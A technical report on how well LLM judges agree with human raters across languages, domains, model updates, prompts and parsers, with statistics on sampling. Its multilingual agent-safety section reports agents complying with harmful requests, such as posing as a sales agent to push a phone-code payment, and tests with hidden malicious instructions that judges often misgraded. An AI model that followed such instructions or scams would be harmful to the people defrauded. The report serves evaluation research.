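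Language explains only part of the disagreement between judges and people, since even in English the smaller judge disagreed with people on about one leak task in three. The judges did worse on leaks than on fraud in every language except Hindi, where the larger judge did slightly better on leaks. The Kenyan team, which labelled the Swahili transcripts, points out that it is often unclear what counts as a privacy breach, for instance when nobody can verify who the recipient is.

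### How the judges went wrong on transcripts

One task asked the agent to pose as a sales agent and tell a customer to pay through a phone code. According to the human annotators, both agents fully complied in English and in Telugu. The smaller judge correctly failed the English run but passed the Telugu one.

The Canadian team checked the Farsi data for this pattern by counting cases where people gave the English and Farsi runs the same verdict but the judge gave them different ones. This happened in 5% of cases for the larger judge and 15% for the smaller one. The two transcripts also differed in wording, so language may not be the only cause, but these figures come closer to isolating its effect than the overall discrepancy rates do.

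Other errors came from misreading the task. In one case, the judges classified a user's request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. In others, an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask for clarification. People counted starting as a failure, but some judges passed the agent because it hadn't finished the task. One judge labelled a result an outright refusal despite noting that the agent had started a harmful task.

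The judges' instructions may have made such errors more likely. The judge had to identify the type of task before grading the run, and the rules differ between types. An agent that asks for clarification should pass if the request is vague but harmless and fail if it is malicious, so a mistake about the type can reverse the verdict. The French team pointed out that the organisers already knew each task's type, and tried a prompt without this step. Giving the judge the type would remove one source of error with almost no extra work.

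### When the errors cancel

In most languages, the judges were more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. Leniency could also vary within a language. In Farsi, the smaller judge's errors were mostly lenient on fraud and more often strict on leaks. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score to correct for leniency would therefore make some scores less accurate.

For each type of task, the Japanese team compared the pass rate given by people with the rate given by one of the judges. The table shows the team's English results as numbers of tasks passed instead of rates.

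| Type of task | Larger agent: people | Larger agent: judge | Smaller agent: people | Smaller agent: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (93) | 46 | 61 | 31 | 49 |
| Hidden malicious instruction (38) | 25 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Vague or risky request (25) | 17 | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| All (156) | 88 | 88 | 41 | 72 |

For the larger agent, the judge passed 15 too many of the harmful requests and 15 too few of the tasks with hidden instructions. These errors cancelled out, so the judge and the annotators both gave a pass rate of 56%, even though they disagreed on at least 30 of the 156 transcripts. For the smaller agent, the errors were mostly false passes, and the judge gave a pass rate of 46% compared with the annotators' 26%. As a result, the gap between the two agents was only 10 points under the judge's grading, compared with 30 under the annotators'.

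The strictness about hidden instructions did not appear in every language. In Farsi, the larger judge disagreed with people on only 4% of such tasks. The Japanese team's labels for the models may differ from those in the main report, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the language or the judge.

In the Swahili results, the judges' reliability also depended on which agent they were grading. On fraud tasks, the smaller judge disagreed with people on 22% of the larger agent's transcripts and 53% of the smaller agent's. The larger judge's rates were 20% and 40%. The Kenyan team explains that the smaller agent often asked for more input when it should have refused, which made its runs hard to classify. Error rates measured on one agent may therefore be wrong for another, even in the same language and field.

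Seah and colleagues based the agents' official pass rates on the human labels, so these errors did not distort them. The Korean team, however, used only the judges to grade some extra tests. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, but in one model family the larger version did worse on fraud. The team could not tell whether the larger model was less safe or the judges had mislabelled its runs.

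### What the annotators could see

In the chat exercise, annotators worked from a sheet that named the model that had written the answer and showed the judge's verdict and reasons beside the column for their own verdict. The Japanese team warned that this could bias the labels and recommended hiding both the model's name and the judge's output. The Korean team reported that the judge's output sometimes helped reviewers reconsider difficult cases. Seeing it may well have improved some labels, but a label that has moved towards the judge's verdict is no longer an independent check on the judge.

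The discrepancy rates in the chat exercise may therefore be too low. The same influence might help explain why the Japanese annotators never overruled a rejection, although a lenient judge could also produce that result by rejecting only the clearest cases.

After this feedback, the organisers of the agent exercise kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, so annotators no longer had them in view while labelling. The labelling was not strictly blind, because annotators could still look up the verdicts.

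### How much weight the figures can bear

With 156 tasks per language, chance alone makes the rates uncertain. If a judge disagrees with people on 25% of 156 transcripts, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 156) = 0.068

or about 7 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 32%. Pooling the two agents' transcripts gives 312 and cuts the margin to about 5 points, or somewhat more if both agents' runs of a task tend to mislead the judge in the same way. The gap between the larger judge's best and worst languages, 15% and 36%, is too wide to put down to chance alone. A gap of a few points between Telugu, Hindi and Swahili could easily be chance.

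The margin doesn't cover the other sources of error. The agent results come from a single run in each language, and agents can behave differently on a second attempt. The chat results also come from single runs, although repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar results. Faults in the translated tools caused some agents to fail, which made their transcripts harder to grade.

The human labels are uncertain too. A single annotator labelled the Farsi chat answers, and another labelled the Telugu ones. For the agent exercise, the Canadian team had a second person review the Telugu labels, which catches slips but is weaker than two people labelling independently. When four Korean reviewers assessed the same chat answers, they sometimes disagreed considerably, and sometimes a reviewer changed their own verdict the second time. Without an overall rate of agreement between annotators, we can't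 tell how much of a 25% discrepancy comes from the judge's errors.

Some of the agent tasks had no clear right answer. Annotators had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In doubtful cases, some annotators gave a pass or a fail, while others were more likely to mark the run as impossible to assess. Because the official discrepancy rate excludes those runs, an annotator who uses that option freely may remove the hardest cases and make the judge look better.

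Seah and colleagues suggest that judges agree with people less on agent transcripts than on chat answers, but note that the two exercises are not directly comparable. In Swahili, the discrepancy rate rose from no more than 5% in the chat exercise to about 38% and 42% for the two judges in the agent exercise. But the judges, the tested models, the tasks and the pass criteria had all changed, and the annotators no longer saw the judge's verdict beside their own. Long transcripts probably are harder to grade, but these results can't show how much of the rise was due to length.

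Neither exercise had a judge grade the same outputs before and after an update. The results therefore show how unevenly particular judges performed in 2025, but don't measure how any judge changed over time.

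## Why a judge reliable in one field of work fails in another

In the agent exercise, the judges did worse on leaks than on fraud even when the transcripts were in English. Changing the type of work can also change how the judges rank. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three sets of paired answers. Llama 3.3 ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels show which answer people preferred, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where they show which answer is correct.

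A judge that does well in one field may fail in another because it lacks the knowledge needed there or because it never sees the evidence. Experts in the new field may also disagree about the criterion, so no judge could match them all.

### What the judge does not know

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 survey, reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators fell from 0.78 for concepts in their original form to 0.24 for altered ones. An altered concept can still sound like medicine, so a judge needs to know the real one to notice the change. Missing knowledge may not explain the whole fall, since altering the concepts could also change the mix of right and wrong items, which affects kappa.

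Feedback on student programs is a harder case. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models for feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, and people labelled the feedback from six of them. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. To reject bad feedback, a judge has to work out what the student intended and what the code actually does. It must also check the diagnosis and the suggested fix separately, because one can be right when the other is wrong.

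Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would be right about 91% of the time:

0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.907

A judge that accepted everything would do slightly better, at 92.5%. Even a majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

Being good at writing feedback did not make a model reliable at judging it. Jain and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as excellent at writing feedback, and it was the best at rejecting bad feedback, with a specificity of 53.5%, but it also had the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. A judge's reliability therefore seems to depend on its general tendency to agree as well as its knowledge of programming.

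### What the judge does not see

A judge may know what to check but be unable to check it. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 100 tasks based on the work of junior investment bankers, such as valuing a company in Excel or preparing slides for a client. The average task takes a banker five hours. Experienced bankers wrote about 150 pass-or-fail grading criteria per task.

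One task asked for a spreadsheet that would show how a merger affects earnings. The agent did the calculations in Python and copied only the results into Excel. Changing the purchase price would therefore change nothing else, which made the spreadsheet useless to a banker. The spreadsheet scored 22 out of 100. A judge that received only the cell values as plain text could not tell that the formulas were missing. When bankers compared pairs of finished files without the criteria in front of them, many later admitted that they had not checked for formulas either.

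The benchmark's judge, Gandalf, is therefore an agent itself. It opens the spreadsheets and slides, runs code on them, and can use the same data sources as the agent it is grading. It also receives a document explaining investment banking conventions. Its verdicts come from a language model, so it is a judge and not an executable verifier, though its developers call it a verifier.

To test Gandalf, two bankers independently graded 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements to produce a consensus.

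| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and consensus | 88.2% | 0.76 |
| First banker and second banker | 84.6% | 0.69 |
| First banker and consensus | 90.9% | 0.82 |
| Second banker and consensus | 85.8% | 0.72 |

The judge's sensitivity was 93% and its specificity 81%, so the main risk is that it passes work that should fail. Its accuracy barely changed when Lau and colleagues ran it three times.

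In November 2026, a team from the same company, Handshake AI, published a larger test, *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). It compared Gandalf with three other judges on 24 banking tasks and 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as booking appointments and sending messages. All four judges used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the percentage of human labels each judge disagreed with.

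| Judge | How it examines the work | Banking | Personal assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Inspects files and app data, choosing its own checks | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| AutoRubric | Reads the transcript only | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from changed files | 10.3 | 21.8 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Inspects files in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5 | 19.8 |

Archipelago was almost as accurate as Gandalf in banking, but its discrepancy rate doubled in personal assistance because it wrongly failed more of the criteria that the agents had met. The published error rates were about 10% in banking and 50% in personal assistance. A banking agent's work is mostly in its files. When an assistant sends a message, the proof is in the messaging app, and text extracted from files may not show it. AutoRubric never opens a file, but the transcript it uses can show that the agent sent the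 message. A program that queries the app could check this directly.

The complete systems compared here differ in several ways, so the results can't prove that access to evidence caused the whole gap. The personal-assistant data are private, so other researchers can't repeat that part of the test.

### Which design choices mattered

Dücker and colleagues also varied parts of Gandalf on the banking tasks. Their main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unmet criteria that the judge catches with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are correct.

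Removing the banking guidance, the data tools or both made no clear difference to Gandalf's F1, which stayed between 0.873 and 0.881, though the guidance made Gandalf slightly stricter. The agents had often saved the relevant data in their files, and many criteria stated the expected number, so the guidance and tools may have added little. Guidance could matter more where the criteria don't state a field's conventions.

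The number of criteria Gandalf graded per session had a small effect on its F1, which was 0.858 with 64 criteria, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with four. Grading four at a time cost about seven times as much as grading 64 at a time.

The choice of model had a much larger effect, with F1 ranging from 0.719 to 0.895. Models with similar F1 scores could also make very different errors. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.864 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.849, a gap small enough to be chance. On the 2,464 criteria, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly passed 92 fewer than Gemini and wrongly failed 155 more. From those counts, Gandalf would pass about 66% of the criteria with Gemini, the same as the human graders, but only 56% with GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that chose between the two by F1 alone could lower every agent's score by about ten points without noticing that the judge was the cause.

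The results also suggest that letting a judge explore the work for itself matters more than how it does so. RewardKit, a separately developed judge that also inspects files in the agent's environment, came within 0.012 of Gandalf's F1 with each of four models. Dücker and colleagues did not test a version of Gandalf without this ability, so the ability's exact contribution is unknown.

### Criteria on which experts disagree

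When experts disagree, even a knowledgeable judge with all the evidence can't match all of them. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared a judge's verdicts with human ratings of whether software patches were valid. The judge wrongly passed 22 patches, and on 14 of those the human raters had also disagreed before reaching a consensus. One recurring dispute was whether to accept a fix that also changed unrelated code. A clearer criterion could settle that question in a way that a better model can't.

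*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement between AI judges and people of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting information from records, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with one another at only 0.57 to 0.73 on such tasks, so much of the apparent drop in the judges' reliability may come from the difficulty of the questions.

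Results for legal summaries are harder to interpret because nobody measured how closely the lawyers who scored them agreed with each other. Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Legal Knowledge*, studied headnotes, the short summaries that help lawyers find relevant court decisions. Models wrote 189 headnotes for decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court in German, French and Italian. DeepSeek V3 and two lawyers scored them against the official headnotes, from 1 to 3 on five criteria.

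The judge's scores correlated with the lawyers' at 0.30 for identifying the right legal considerations, 0.27 for citing the right articles of law, and 0.07 for clarity, which is close to no relationship. For the overall score, the correlation was 0.26, no better than that of ROUGE-L, a simple measure of how much wording two texts share.

Rolshoven and colleagues conclude that judges are most reliable on concrete points and do poorly on the finer qualities of legal writing. Disagreement among lawyers about what counts as clear could also explain the low figure for clarity. The team used its limited budget to cover more language combinations instead of having both lawyers score the same headnotes, so it is unclear whether the judge failed to recognise clear writing or the lawyers had different ideas of it. Neither the judge nor the two lawyers saw the full court decision, so the scores are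 also a poor measure of mistakes that only the decision would reveal.

### Why the human ceiling belongs beside the judge's score

The human ceiling is the level of agreement between people grading the same material. Suppose a judge has a kappa of 0.50 with experts. If the experts' kappa with one another is 0.85, the judge needs work. If it is also 0.50, a new judge probably won't help, and the team should start by clarifying the criterion.

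The ceiling is easy to set too low. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three software studies that had compared a judge with the median of several people's ratings. In one study, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. They agreed with one another at 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles many raters and counts near misses as partial agreement. The judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.28 against the students' median rating, so it seemed to do better than a person.

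But the comparison was unfair to the students, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than another student's rating. He and colleagues left out one student at a time and compared that student's ratings with the median of the other eight. The students' agreement rose to 0.40, above the judge's, although with so few pieces of code the gap could be chance. Across all three studies, the original judges scored below people on every criterion once the comparison was fair. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges instead brought no consistent improvement.

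A second mistake is to look only at the items that people dispute. On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the median rating for content was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among people was about zero. Choosing items because the raters disagreed guarantees low agreement among them, so this gap is not evidence of superhuman judgment. When He and colleagues replaced the model with a person who had played no part in the selection, that person had a similar lead.

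The banking figures support the claim that the judge performs about as well as a banker, but not that it performs better. The judge's 88.2% is agreement with a consensus, while the bankers' 84.6% is agreement between two individuals. Compared with the consensus, the bankers scored 85.8% and 90.9%, one below the judge's score and one above it. The bankers' scores are probably somewhat inflated, because their own verdicts helped form the consensus.

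The ceiling also changed in the later study. Two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the 2,464 criteria, with a kappa of 0.82, while Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the final labels on 90.8%. This was higher than the judge's agreement in the first study, but now slightly below the bankers' agreement with each other. The tasks and the agents' files had changed, so a team should measure the ceiling on the same sample as the judge rather than reuse a figure from another sample.

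Agreement between human graders also depends on who they are. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the study's author and one clinician agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on 50 answers, but two independent clinicians reached only 0.47. Agreement between a test's designers and their colleagues may be weak evidence of agreement across the profession.

A judge can match the human ceiling and still be biased. In the same study, GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the human reference on 16 answers and stricter on only one. Because nearly all of these errors were lenient, they raise the average score instead of cancelling out.

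### What a field's average can hide

Agreement for a whole field combines criteria that may be very different to judge. Gandalf's results on the 1,356 banking criteria included these three categories:

| Type of criterion | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical correctness | 91.5% | 96.4% | 86.8% |
| Presentation | 90.0% | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| Following instructions | 83.5% | 93.5% | 60.4% |

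The judge passed about 40% of the instruction-following criteria that the agents had failed. Agreement is still only eight points lower than for technical correctness, because the agents met most of the instruction-following criteria and the judge usually passed the ones they met. The gap in kappa, calculated from the published rates, is wider, with about 0.58 for instruction following and 0.83 for technical correctness. An agent that calculates correctly but ignores instructions would therefore get a better score than it deserves.

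An average can even hide a criterion on which the judge is no better than chance. CodeVisionary, one of the newer judges that He and colleagues tested, has several AI agents discuss a score. On summaries of Java code, its agreement with people was 0.57 for content, 0.53 for conciseness and 0.02 for fluency. It was close to the human level on conciseness but useless on fluency, where the human level was 0.52. The average of 0.37 hides this difference and suggests a mediocre judge.

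Breaking results down by criterion and language together can show where to look first. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared a GPT-5.4 Mini judge with eight trained annotators on 3,864 grading decisions about a medical assistant. They agreed on 95.4% overall. Agreement in each cell, in per cent, was:

| Type of criterion | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 96.5 | 95.8 |
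| Clinical interpretation | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Use of context | 93.6 | 91.1 |
| Hallucination and safety | 96.4 | 95.2 |

Agreement is high in every cell, but the discrepancy rate ranges from 3.5% to 8.9%. Disagreement is highest on the use of context in both languages, so improving the judge's handling of context could help in both. The agreement rates are raw and cover only one model's answers, and it is hard to say how good they are without kappa or the annotators' agreement with one another.

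*AI Consilium* (2026), which tests medical second opinions, recommends validating a judge against physicians on each criterion separately. It cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which even the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the judges' verdicts helped only a little.

Separate checks need enough examples of both success and failure. Gandalf agreed with bankers 97% of the time on risk and compliance criteria, its highest agreement rate in any category. But there were only 11 of these criteria, and the published rates imply that the agents had met only one. Gandalf recognised that success in two of its three runs, which is far too little evidence to estimate its sensitivity.

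## What a model update does to a judge

When a team measures its judge's sensitivity and specificity in every cell, the figures apply only to the model, prompt, settings and verdict-reading code it used. A change to any of these can make the figures wrong, and someone outside the team may have made the change.

### Five ways a judge can change

Most teams use a judge hosted by a provider. They may be able to choose between a general model name, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time, and the name of one dated version. Choosing the dated version, known as pinning, protects against only one of five common causes of change.

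| What changes | Example | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind an unchanged name | The provider swaps in a newer model without notice | Yes |
| The versions on offer | The provider retires the pinned version, so the team has to move | No, it only postpones the move |
| The scoring prompt | A colleague rewrites or translates the rubric | No |
| The serving settings | Someone lowers the judge's reasoning effort to save money | No |
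| The code that reads verdicts | New code counts an unreadable verdict as a fail | No |

A dated model version keeps a judge fixed only if the provider leaves that version unchanged, which customers can't easily check. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep a copy of the weights, so silent swaps and retirements don't affect it. Whichever model it uses, a team controls the prompt, most of the settings and the code, and can record them alongside every score.

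Evidence that updates change a model's behaviour dates back to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two versions of each model often behaved differently on the same questions. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because those models are long out of date and it did not test them as judges.

Pinning a judge keeps scores comparable, but they may become less accurate as a team's agents improve. Dietz and colleagues, who study search engines, point out that researchers usually validate a judge on the systems that exist at the time. They warn that a judge built on an outdated model may fail to recognise the strengths of a much newer system.

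A forced switch to a new judge model can also introduce a new bias. Judges tend to favour text from their own model family, so if the replacement belongs to the same family as one of the agents being compared, that agent may suddenly gain an advantage. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for judging, though they note that models from different families are trained on overlapping text and may still share some preferences.

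### Two upgrade paths

Yang and colleagues tested whether a judge improves when its underlying model is upgraded. They used two upgrade paths. The first was four sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters). The second was four successive MiniMax releases (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7), which is closer to what a provider's customers experience.

All eight judges graded the same material from four datasets. They picked the better of two answers in LLMBar, PandaLM and a sample of nearly 2,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on such pairs. They graded 200 answers to technical questions on a three-level scale in Judge's Verdict.

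Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring models on a path by counting the items that only the older or smaller judge got right and the items that only its successor got right. If the upgrade made no difference to accuracy, the two counts should be about equal. Three steps on each path and three datasets of paired answers gave 18 comparisons. About one of these would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so the team applied a correction that requires stronger evidence.

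Only two gains remained significant after the correction, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar and by a smaller amount on Chatbot Arena. Between consecutive MiniMax releases, accuracy changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points on any of the three datasets, and none of those changes was significant even before the correction.

Larger models did not always score higher, either. On Judge's Verdict, the largest Qwen3 judge matched the human labels 53.0% of the time and the smallest 59.5%, although with 200 items that gap could be chance. No judge led on every benchmark. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar (90.0%) and Judge's Verdict (68.0%), MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM (85.7%), and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena (74.2%). GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro were the two extra models included for reference.

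The MiniMax results don't rule out changes that would matter to a team facing a routine update. Suppose two releases differed in correctness on 42 of LLMBar's 419 items. Even the uncorrected test would count the difference as significant only if the split was at least 28 to 14, a gain of 3.3 points. Teams often compare agents whose scores differ by less than that.

Two judges can each be right on 80 of 100 items and disagree on as many as 40. If a pass/fail judge loses specificity and gains the same amount of sensitivity, its accuracy on an even mix of successes and failures stays the same, but every agent's score goes up. Pairwise comparisons can't detect this leniency because the judge has to pick a winner each time.

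Checking that the new judge ranks agents in the same order as the old one is an even weaker test. Dietz and colleagues cite work by Mehri and Eskenazi on conversational systems, in which automatic measures could rank the systems exactly as people did even though their correlation with people's judgments of individual items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

Yang and colleagues also tested how often a judge's verdict on LLMBar changed when the two answers swapped places. The smallest Qwen3 judge changed its verdict on 32.0% of items and the MiniMax judges on 11.7% to 14.7%, with the newest MiniMax release, M2.7, at 14.7%. A measure of how much harmless padding swayed the judge was also lower for MiniMax, at about 0.13 compared with 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3.

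Across the eight judges, higher accuracy went with fewer position flips (a correlation of −0.96), but this result comes from one dataset and two model families. Position flips can occur only when a judge compares two agents' runs, though a judge that grades one run at a time can still have other biases.

### Why repeated votes add little

A team worried that a judge is unreliable might have it grade each output five times and take the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on whether its errors are independent across the five gradings.

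Let p be the accuracy of a single vote and ρ the correlation between errors in repeated votes on the same item. If ρ is 0, the votes are independent. If ρ is 1, the votes on any item are all right or all wrong, so repeating the vote does not improve accuracy.

Yang and colleagues assume that each item has its own chance of receiving a correct vote. These chances vary between items according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with the parameters

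α = p·s and β = (1 − p)·s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

The average chance is p. As ρ rises, more items have a chance close to 0 or 1, so the judge gets them wrong nearly every time or right nearly every time.

If a hypothetical judge is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right 94% of the time. If the votes are correlated with ρ at 0.7, the model gives about 81%, so four extra votes per item add less than one percentage point of accuracy.

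Real judges made highly correlated errors. On LLMBar, the correlation ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for repeated votes from a Qwen3 judge and between 0.66 and 0.71 for a MiniMax judge. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of items with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The statistical model that allowed for correlated errors predicted the juries' accuracy to within 2 points every time. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on PandaLM.

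Repeated votes are therefore poor protection against an update. They smooth out verdicts that vary from run to run, but an update can change which items the judge gets wrong every time, and all five votes then change together. Mixing different models should limit the damage from any one provider's update, since only some of the votes would change. But the mixed juries that Yang and colleagues tested also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so the models shared some weaknesses.

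### Strong models near chance on research proposals

General ability may also be a poor guide to how well a new model will judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well 19 models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer, a question with no answer to look up.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing them with a partner. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. To estimate how well a person would do, the team compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and found that they matched 77% of the time.

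The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs, and the lowest score was about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general agent tasks at the time, yet both scored near chance. In a test where the models saw the researchers' rubric, Opus 5 scored 51% and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 55%.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. Even the top score is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 models all guessed independently, there would be a nearly even chance that at least one would reach 60%. Fable 5's score did rise with reasoning effort in two test formats, which is some evidence of skill, although both formats used the same pairs.

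Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well each proposal answered the question it responded to, which the rubric told graders not to do. The models did this particularly when both proposals responded to the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A consistent bias like this can push a judge's accuracy below chance, which random errors alone would not do.

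The labels also have limits. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. Before the discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference, so people would probably agree less often on proposals in general.

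Predicting researchers' taste is very different from checking whether an agent booked a flight. A newer model might well improve at checking bookings and stay near chance on proposals. The results are a reason to test a replacement judge on the work it will grade, whatever its general reputation.

### Changes that pinning leaves open

A new prompt can change a judge as much as a new model can. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. The table shows the percentage of the time that Llama 3.3 agreed with experts under two prompts.

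| | Standard prompt | "Aggressive" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals recognised (sensitivity) | 100.0 | 74.4 |
| Unsound proposals recognised (specificity) | 5.4 | 55.6 |

Under the standard prompt, the judge approved nearly everything. If half the proposals in an evaluation were sound, switching prompts would lower the pass rate from 97% to 59%, with the same model and the same proposals. Llama isn't a good judge here under either prompt, but a team that saw only the pass rates might think the proposals had become worse.

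Reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model generates before it answers, can also affect a judge's score. On the TASTE pairs, Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. When it rated each proposal separately, it scored 46% and 58%. Baig and colleagues found no other model that improved with effort in both formats, so a setting that barely affects one judge may matter for its replacement.

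The effect of changing the prompt's content also depends on the judge. Showing the models the researchers' rubric raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60%. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences to the rubric then raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Some of these shifts could be chance because there were few pairs, but they fit the dependence on the judge that Mehrabi and colleagues found across languages.

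A judge usually produces text, and the parser, the code that extracts the verdict from that text, is the easiest part to overlook. Someone has to decide what the parser does when it can't find a verdict.

Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. When the smallest Qwen3 judge debated with GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by almost 32 points between the first round and the final decision. But when the parser couldn't read a verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. The program saved neither the original text nor a record of these failures. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the judge producing readable verdicts later on, and the experiment would have to be repeated to find out how much.

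An update can cause the same trouble by changing how a judge writes its verdicts. Suppose the judge in the earlier A/B example normally ends with the English word "pass" or "fail", but a new version writes a tenth of its language B verdicts in B. The parser can't read these and counts them as fails. The score in B drops from 62.5% to about 56%, even though the verdicts themselves haven't changed. Recording the share of unreadable verdicts in each language would reveal the problem.

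Excluding unreadable verdicts is usually safer than guessing what they were, but it can still distort a comparison if one judge fails to produce a readable verdict on the hardest items. For their main comparison of neighbouring models, Yang and colleagues used only items on which both judges' verdicts were readable, which prevents a difference in readability from being counted as a difference in judgment.

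### When total agreement rises and one language gets worse

Suppose 90% of a team's outputs are in language A and 10% are in language B, and the agent truly succeeds on half of the outputs in each language. As in the first example, the judge starts with a sensitivity of 0.95 in both languages and a specificity of 0.90 in A and 0.70 in B. An update then raises specificity to 0.95 in A and lowers it to 0.60 in B, while sensitivity stays the same.

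Because half the outputs are successes, agreement with people in each language is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Pooled agreement gives A nine times the weight of B.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in A | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Agreement in B | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Pooled agreement | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| Judge's score for A | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Judge's score for B | 62.5% | 67.5% |

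A team that checks only the pooled figure will see an improvement of almost two points and approve the new judge. But in language B, the judge now passes 40% of the failures, up from 30%. The agent is equally good in both languages, yet the judge now scores it 17.5 points higher in B, up from 10.

Agreement falls by 5 points in B and rises by only 2.5 in A, so pooled agreement improves whenever B makes up less than a third of the outputs. Giving both languages equal weight would show a decline here, from 87.5% to 86.3%. But that average would also rise if the gain in A were larger than the loss in B, so the dependable check is to look at each language separately.

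The claim that real updates affect languages differently is an inference from separate findings. Fu and Liu found that verdicts vary between languages, and the Mistral and Qwen3 comparisons showed that changing the judge can affect fields or datasets unevenly. None of these studies measured how much an update changes verdicts in each language. Yang and colleagues say that more languages still need testing.

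To measure it, a team would have the old and new judges grade the same human-labelled outputs in every language. The main obstacle would be having too few labels in the smaller languages. If the team in the example drew 200 outputs at random, only about 20 would be in B, and the five-point fall in agreement there would be just one extra disagreement.

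## Building a human-labelled sample that covers every language and domain

To find out how a judge performs in a language that makes up a tenth of its work, a team has to decide in advance how many outputs people will label in that language, because labels are expensive. The same applies to each field of work.

### Choosing the outputs

The team starts by listing its cells, one for each combination of language and domain for which it will report a score or make a decision. Some languages also need splitting by place, such as Bengali in Dhaka and Kolkata. Each split adds a cell that needs its own labels, so the team should split only where it has a reason to expect verdicts or errors to differ.

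Within each cell, the team draws outputs at random from real runs in that language. The sample should include outputs from every agent the team wants to compare, since the judges in the Swahili exercise made many more errors on one agent than on the other.

Several runs of the same task are worth less than runs of different tasks, because whatever misled the judge once will probably mislead it again. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of labels by

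1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between the judge's errors on runs of the same task. If 196 labels come from 49 tasks with four runs each, and r is 0.5, the divisor is 2.5 and the labels are worth about 78 independent ones. Labelling one run of each of 196 tasks would avoid the loss.

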